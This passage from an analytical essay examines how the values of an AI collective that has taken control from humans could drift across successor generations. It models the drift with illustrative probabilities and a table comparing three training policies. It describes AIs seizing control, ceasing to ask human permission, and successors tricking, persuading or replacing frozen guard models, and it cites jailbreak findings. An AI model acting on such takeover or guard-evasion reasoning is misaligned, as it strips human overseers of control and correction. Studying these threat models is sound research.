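An aim such as acquiring resources, which is useful for almost any work, is more likely to last because successors can relearn it from experience. If a model without the aim has a 50% chance of relearning it in the next round, the aim is present about 91% of the time in the long run. The probabilities are invented, but the contrast doesn't depend on their exact size. Concern for humans would be especially vulnerable once the collective was in control, because humans could no longer reward that concern.

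Seizing control would also change behaviour even if the reference model stayed fixed, because fixing a model doesn't settle what its values imply in new circumstances. The January model learned to ask permission from users who could say no. If no user had any authority, the same model would be in a situation unlike any in its training, and it might extend that lesson in unexpected ways.

### When drift looks like progress

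The members of a collective may not believe their values have drifted. Most people regard the abolition of slavery as moral progress and wouldn't want to return to their ancestors' values for the sake of consistency. Agents that had stopped consulting humans could likewise describe the old habit as a prejudice they had outgrown, and a judge whose values had drifted with theirs would agree.

An AI collective that rejected a fixed reference might occasionally be right, because a strict reference model also blocks good changes. If the collective cared about getting its values right, it would have an honest reason to reject one. Omohundro argues that agents will usually protect their goals from change, but an agent could also have the goal of improving its other values through reflection. Such an agent would accept some changes and would need a way to tell them from drift.

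The collective could test a change by asking the original model whether it accepts the change after hearing the reasons for it. But models are easy to persuade, as Geng and colleagues found with GPT-5. A collective that kept trying different arguments would probably find some that the original accepted, whether or not they were good. The test would mean more if the original also heard the best case against the change, prepared by agents who had something to gain from its rejection, and if the collective kept count of its failed attempts to persuade the original instead of starting again after each one.

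### What a stored original could do

A stored copy of the original weights limits drift only if the collective runs it and some agent with power acts on its answers. Suppose the rules require the original to approve every training run. After a century, it would know nothing about what had happened since its own training, so somebody would have to brief it. The agents asking for approval would know the most about their own plans and would be tempted to write the briefing. If they did, the original would be judging their account of the change, in a context they had chosen.

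Letting the original look things up for itself would help somewhat, but later generations would also have produced most of what it found, and its judgment might start to shift as it read. The collective could wipe the original's memory after each decision. That would stop notes from piling up, but the original would not remember that it had turned down a similar request the week before.

A more robust arrangement would put copies of the original in charge of the training hardware. These guards would run on frozen weights, with fresh memories, and could refuse to start a run, so a drifted majority could not overrule them by a vote alone. But the guards would face far more capable successors, much as human overseers of advanced AI would. The successors could trick, persuade or replace them. Wolf and colleagues needed only about three sentences to make Llama 2 behave badly, and a successor that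 had studied the guards for years would know much better what to write.

Salib's argument implies that the original model has a motive to set up guards before it trains anything, since it has the most to lose from a changed successor. After several rounds of drift, the agents in charge would have less reason to set up guards, and any new guards would be copies of a model that had already drifted. The collective's values at the moment of takeover could therefore matter a great deal. If only its notes had caused the drift by then, the original weights would still be available, but the agents deciding whether to use them would be reading those same notes.

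### Three policies

A collective could keep its weights frozen, train each successor from the original weights, or continue from the latest weights without any reference. The coding company's habit of deleting files without asking shows how these options differ. The original model does this 10% of the time, and notes multiply the odds by six. Suppose each generation's notes have the same effect, and training closes half the gap, in log odds, between the starting weights and the agents that wrote the transcripts. The table shows how often the agents would delete without asking.

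| Policy | No notes, after 1 round | No notes, after 3 rounds | No notes, after 10 rounds | With notes, after 10 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen weights | 10% | 10% | 10% | 40% |
| Successors trained from the original | 21% | 35% | 40% | 80% |
| Continued training, no reference | 21% | 62% | 99.9% | over 99.9% |

Freezing the weights keeps the reset intact, but all new learning then has to happen through notes, so the agents would have to look up every skill acquired since the takeover. They could still become more powerful through faster hardware and more agents, and this might be enough for a long time if the collective had no competitors.

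Training each successor from the original weights looks like a reasonable compromise in the table because training passes on only half the difference. If it passed on 80%, the rate without notes would climb towards 99% under this policy too. Each successor starts from the original weights but learns from the latest generation's transcripts, so the better the copying, the less the original weights limit the drift. A stricter version would use only transcripts from agents that run on the original model. The rate without notes would then stay at 21% if training passed on half the difference, and at 40% if copying were perfect, however many rounds the collective trained. But successors could learn only from what the original model was able to do.

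This policy also takes more computing power with each round. If every round adds 20 kinds of job, continuing to train the latest model for ten rounds means teaching 200 in all. Starting from the original each time means teaching 20, then 40, and so on up to 200, for a total of 1,100. After 100 rounds, the totals are 2,000 and 101,000. A collective with vast resources might not care, but any group inside it that wanted to save computing power would have an argument for starting from a more recent model just once.

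Continued training costs the least and keeps every skill, so developers already use it for frequent updates. A collective that never chose a method would also end up using it, because its routines would pass on whatever the last round produced. The outcome in the table isn't inevitable, because the notes may lose their effect over time. But nothing in the process would bring the rate back down, and a tenth-generation agent that always deleted files without asking would have no record of ever having asked, unless somebody had kept the first model and was willing to run it.
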